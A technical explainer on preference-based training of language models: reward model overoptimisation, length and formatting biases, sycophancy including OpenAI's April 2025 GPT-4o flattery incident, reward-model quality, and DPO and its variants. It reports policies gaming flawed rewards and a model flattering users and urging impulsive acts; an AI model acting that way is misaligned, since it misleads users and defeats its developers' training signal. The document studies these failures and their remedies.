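Training can make a reward model's rare mistakes common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three responses. Two are common and fairly good, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare and worse, at 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the rare response has in abundance. If the feature takes the values 0.1, 0.1 and 1 (invented figures), the rewards are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64, and the ideal policy changes as follows:

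| β | Share of the good response | Share of the middling response | Share of the bad response | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 2% | 12% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, while acceptability rises at first and then falls below its starting point. With a moderate penalty, the policy mostly moves from the middling response to the good one, which the reward model correctly scores higher. When the penalty is weak, the policy moves to the bad response, which the reward model overrates.

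#### The 2022 experiments

Measuring this effect with people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model's scores instead. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" reward model, as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

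The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas described the gold score's change well, with $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \ln d).$$

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

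Larger proxies had smaller $b$ coefficients, so the policy could move further before its quality declined. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from training, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

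Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so a KL divergence of 6 represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, and the other half is noise. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond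 the point where extra length helps.

Their experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between what annotators choose and what people want, which can also cause over-optimisation.

#### Later results

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that besides rising and then falling, quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall before rising, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

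Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified setting where the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

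$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average, so the possible gain grows very slowly with the data. For developers, this means that ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only about 2.3.

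To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit these data almost equally well, although $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit the results from the larger proxies better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows by only about 40%. The researchers also reweighted the sampled responses with the ideal-policy formula and got similar results, but they did not train a policy.

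### Penalties, fresh comparisons and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle at a shorter distance, which the researchers could also have achieved by stopping earlier. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful if quality would otherwise decline, but a developer cannot tell from the proxy score when to stop.

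Collecting fresh comparisons corrects the reward model on the responses the policy now produces. Anthropic did this weekly with its early assistant. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds of equal length. Assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, they predicted an extra gain of $b_2\, d \ln k$, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

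In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. After the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end.

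Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and clearly better than using only the latest comparisons. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

Researchers combine several reward models into an ensemble in the hope that the models make different mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the models from all rounds, the policy did no better than with the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to matching training on all the comparisons. However, each model in these ensembles had learned from a different policy's responses, so the results may not apply to ensembles whose models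 all learn from the same data. The models were also very small by current standards.

### Length and formatting

The unwanted features that a reward model favours are often easy to recognise once training has exaggerated them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

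Writing longer answers is a natural shortcut to a higher reward because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes by using them to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The language model trained with the larger reward model also did best on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses, after an adjustment for style. It scored about three percentage points higher on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than one point.

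Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model itself. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrote preferred responses to change surface features such as formatting and verbosity while keeping the content. During training, they checked how much each rewrite changed the reward gap. If the gap depended heavily on surface features, they gave that pair less weight in the usual loss.

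They tested the method on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a correct response against a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. An ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters chose correctly in 41.3% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. The new method raised this to 50.0%, the same as guessing, and raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Calculating the weights only once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts. The researchers did not use either model to train a policy.

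### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels even when it is wrong or unwise. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed the choices Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

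Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training makes this tendency stronger. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $q$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over responses that correct the user. The ideal policy changes the probability of agreement by

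$$\frac{q(1 - q)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

so agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is small if the reference model almost always corrects the user, since $q$ is then close to zero. With a strong penalty, the formula reduces to a comparison of average scores, and agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average.

With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can make a kind of response more common even when its average score is low. Suppose that the reference model agrees 30% of the time and that every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10%, perhaps the warm and fluent ones, score 4, for an average of 0.4. Agreement falls to 28% at $\beta = 4$, as the averages would suggest, but rises to 50% at $\beta = 1$. A developer who tested only $\beta = 4$ would have concluded that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

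Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the annotators' preferences. If the BTL model holds, the difference in average score equals the average log odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Corrections can therefore score higher on average even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are −0.11 and corrections score higher. If the BTL model does not hold, the same conclusion follows only when the annotators' bias is large compared with the model's error.

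Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they did not test this.

They measured how publicly available reward models score responses that agree with a user's false beliefs. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that were correct. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prompt, and an average over all prompts can hide the bias.

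By the same analysis, the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement is to subtract $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing response whenever this quantity is positive. In the example at $\beta = 1$, subtracting 0.85 would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

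#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

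OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

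OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

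OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The explanation fits the conjecture about people who judge responses to their own prompts, since ChatGPT's ratings come from the users themselves. If people like being agreed with, testing with users could miss the problem, because their approval in a trial would have the same bias as their ratings in training.

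### Does a more accurate reward model make a better teacher?

A reward model that always ranks responses correctly is the best possible one for best-of-$n$ sampling. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in reinforcement learning, a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. The policy learns from differences between the scores of the responses it produces. If those scores are nearly equal, the responses' advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the scores rank the responses correctly.

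The relevant quantity is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues tested its effect by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward functions that they had put on a common scale. Their gold reward was an existing reward model. They trained five proxies on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. Five of the seven reward functions show the pattern:

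| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

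Training with the shrunken gold reward raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a proxy even worked better than the gold reward itself. But with longer training, the true reward stopped improving sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are based on only six reward models, the five proxies and the shrunken gold reward. The researchers designed the shrunken gold reward to be accurate but uninformative, so the correlations do not mean that accuracy usually does harm.

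The same reward model can also give widely varying scores to one language model's responses and similar scores to another's. In experiments that trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every language model but were inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

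*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified policy, that some reward model errors can speed up learning. Suppose that the best response is worth 1 but is very rare, a common mediocre response is worth 0.8, and all others are worth −1. Training reinforces the mediocre response first because the policy produces it far more often, and the policy can then take a very long time to shift to the best response. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. The ideal-policy formula doesn't account for the delay because it describes only the policy that training should end with.

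The same researchers ran experiments with 13 reward models and four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true gain from training stayed below 0.4, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore harmless errors. In some settings it was negative. They treated another reward model's scores as the truth, but found similar trends when a GPT model judged the responses.

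Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also have opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models that write out their judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward models had comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

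Accuracy still matters, because a policy that learns quickly from an inaccurate reward gets worse quickly. Malik and colleagues call high benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to use the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to build one that suits their own language model and training setup, rather than simply downloading the top-ranked model.

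## Can a language model learn from the choices without a separate reward model?

Fitting a reward model and then having the policy write new responses for it to score takes a lot of computation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip both steps. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the recorded choices, with a loss much like the one used to fit a reward model.

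### From the ideal policy to a loss

DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward shows which reward would make a particular policy ideal:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

We cannot compute $Z(x)$, but the BTL model needs only the reward gap. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the gap is

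$$r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Applying the logistic function $\sigma$ to the right side gives the probability of the choice in terms of two policies, with no reward left in it. We then replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable:

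$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_n^+ \mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n^+ \mid x_n)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_n^- \mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n^- \mid x_n)} \right).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ in place of the score. Researchers call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

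In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the implicit rewards of the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the original score, so the gaps between them are correct. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the gaps between responses to that prompt.

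Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1. The preferred response is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.3) = 0.55$.

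The odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 20, but the predicted choice is still close to even. To predict that three annotators in four prefer the first response, the policy would have to change these odds by a factor of $3^{1/\beta} = 3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A small $\beta$ therefore allows very large changes to the policy, as it does in reinforcement learning.

The gradient for one pair is

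$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat\Delta)\big)\,\big( \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \big),$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap. Each step pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. As in a reward model, pairs count for more when the current prediction is wrong. The weight $1 - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$ is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy still equals the reference model, and 0.43 for the pair above. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

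DPO needs only the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model assign to responses already in the data, so the policy does not generate any text during training.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still relies on the BTL model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and the two-stage method have the same ideal policy even when the BTL model is false, as long as finite best-fitting scores exist. Dropping the reward model therefore neither removes nor worsens the error from giving each response a single score.

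In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate this error from two others. The BTL model requires the log odds around any three responses to sum to 0 (the triangle condition), so they measure the error by squaring this sum and averaging over random triples. In the earlier example of transitive preferences that do not fit the model, the sum is $\ln 3 + \ln 2 - \ln 1.5 = 1.39$.

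Wills and colleagues' bound on DPO's loss has one term for the limits of the network, one for the shortage of data and one for the violation of the BTL model. A larger network can make the first term as small as we like, and more comparisons reduce the second, but neither changes the third. Under some further assumptions, they also prove that the loss must stay above its theoretical minimum by an amount proportional to the violation.

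#### A policy that can take any form

The derivation also assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, because of this, DPO can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data from annotators who follow the BTL model exactly.

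In one example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ because annotators prefer A, even though B is the best response. At $\beta = 2$, the probabilities of A, B and C become 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.88.

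Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would instead lower $\theta$, because moving probability from A to B increases the average reward. At the same $\beta$, it would raise the average to about 1.13. DPO would also have lowered $\theta$ if most comparisons had been between A and B. When the policy is limited, the outcome of DPO depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training. A penalty restricts these numbers to reward differences that would not affect the result of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after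 AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They did not test reinforcement learning on these questions, so the results do not show how much of reinforcement learning's advantage AuxDPO recovers.

#### Data that cover the relevant responses

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and annotators have compared only the first two. If the loss is lowest when the first is three times as likely as the second, then probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% minimize it, and so do 3%, 1% and 96%. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that never gives the third response as for one that almost always does.

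In the two-stage method, the KL penalty would resolve this, because it applies to every response the policy produces. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports a general result of this kind by Song and colleagues. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its data cover the responses of every policy it might learn, whereas reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's responses. Even full coverage is not enough when the policy is limited. The example with A, B and C shows this, because the reference model there gives every response a substantial probability.

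### When one response always wins

The most influential objection to DPO is that the KL penalty stops constraining the policy when annotators all agree. If every annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, no finite reward gap fits their choices, and DPO can reach an infinite gap only by giving $y^-$ a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better, because most pairs have only one label, which cannot show disagreement. Even if three people judge a pair on which 80% of annotators prefer the first response, all three will pick it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method suffers less because developers do not let reward models fit the data perfectly. The scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no intermediate step at which developers can limit the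 scores, although they can stop training early.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log odds with the plain probability of being preferred. The policy maximises the average probability that its response beats one drawn from the comparison data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no preference can overwhelm the penalty. For recorded choices, this leads to a squared loss,

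$$\left( \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^{\!2}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the difference between the two log ratios is 5. The difference in the worked example was 3, so IPO would continue to widen it, but if it were 7, IPO would reduce it. DPO would keep widening the difference without limit.

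Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely at first, and everyone prefers the first. DPO ends up giving the first response a probability of 100%, however strong the penalty. IPO gives it 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained both methods on three recorded choices (A over B, B over C and A over C). DPO gave A all the probability at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

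IPO has its own drawbacks. Every pair has the same target, whether the preferred response corrects a dangerous error or a punctuation mistake, so IPO can only learn how strong a preference is by averaging over many pairs. The result also depends on which responses were available for comparison, because a response's average chance of winning depends on what it is compared with. The squared loss matches the intended objective only if both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same source. The common practice of pairing the best of several responses with the worst violates this condition. And as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, IPO limits the ratio between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference model. In the case with an unseen third response, IPO has the same problem as DPO.

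The paper that introduced IPO tested it with at most four possible responses and no language model. In Gopalan and colleagues' later test with Llama 3.1 8B, IPO scored 31.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on the public dataset, and DPO scored 27.1%. After training on MMLU-Pro pairs, the two were almost level, at 47.2% and 46.6%.

#### Other direct losses

Raheja and Pochhi describe several more variants. SimPO removes the reference model and uses the average log probability per token as the reward:

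$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma \right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length is meant to discourage long answers, and the margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount. ORPO also works without a reference model. It adds a comparison of the two responses' odds to the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, so that one stage of training does both jobs. KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, does not need pairs at all. It learns from single responses that people have marked as good or bad, and treats gains and losses differently, as Kahneman and Tversky found that people do.

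### When both responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response. Its loss still falls as long as the probability of the rejected response drops by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability taken from the pair must go to other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that it goes to responses outside the data, which no annotator has judged.

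Razin and colleagues produced the effect in a very simple setting. They trained language models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and required a one-token answer. Each figure below is an average over ten prompts, and the last column lists some of the tokens whose probability rose most.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer, before | At its lowest | What gained |
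|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Sure" in other spellings, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the third case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

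Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model represents tokens. Its output layer holds a list of numbers for each token, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Suppose each list is a single number on a scale from no to yes, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.2 (invented figures). A training step moves the model's hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is $-1 - (-1.2) = +0.2$, and so towards "Yes". "No" and "Never" both become less likely, but the loss still improves because the probability of "Never" falls by a slightly larger proportion.

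The same analysis applies to longer responses, where the preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model's hidden states for the two responses are more alike. Razin and colleagues built a similarity score from this relationship and used it to identify the pairs responsible for most of the displacement in real datasets.

They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, a common remedy. IPO produced similar displacement in the one-token experiments, so DPO's infinite gaps are not the cause.

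*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log probability of both responses fell on test data as well as on the training pairs. Displacement probably does the most harm on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

#### Ranking the pairs correctly

Models trained on preferences also often fail to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading models did so in fewer than 60% of pairs from common preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The models did much worse than the paper calculated they would have if training had reached the exact optimum.

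The paper attributes the gap to the DPO loss, which rewards raising the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model, even if the rejected response remains more likely. In the worked example, training multiplied those odds by about 20. If the reference model had made the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, it would still be five times as likely after training, although the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. A low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't mean that training failed to move the policy in the right direction. The paper found that ranking accuracy correlated strongly with how often judges preferred the policy's responses, but only while the policy was still close to the reference model.

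### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning using PPO. In the first test, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive they were. They ran each method with several penalty strengths. At every KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward. Both methods have the same ideal policy, so PPO evidently did not get as close to it as DPO did.

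In the second test, they used the human choices that Stiennon and colleagues had collected to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy was trained to summarise, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

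These results made DPO popular, but they came from small models and one implementation of PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead and found that DPO did about as well.

#### Which model is the limiting one

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assume that the BTL model holds and work out which method should perform better if both have unlimited data and reach their exact optimum. The answer depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the ideal policy.

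| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too weak, the two-stage method loses information in its first stage that DPO would keep. If only the policy is too weak, reinforcement learning finds the best policy available, while DPO can miss it, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. Online DPO, which collects new choices between the current policy's responses, can still miss that policy.

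The policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weaker part, because its task is harder. A reward model judges a finished response, whereas a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities have to reflect the rewards of all possible continuations. A small reward model can therefore still be useful, but the policy needs to be larger.

With limited data, the harder task also requires more comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a reward model that exploits this shrinks like $k \ln d / n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. They cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. At those percentages, with 4,096 features and ignoring constant factors, DPO would need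 roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons. This is a moderate difference, and the proof covers only a special case.

The theory was tested by training GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on safety prompts, with an existing reward model treated as the true reward. Each experiment had three runs. Reinforcement learning with the true reward beat online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the whole policy was trained but only the last part of the reward model was. In a separate experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when there were few comparisons.

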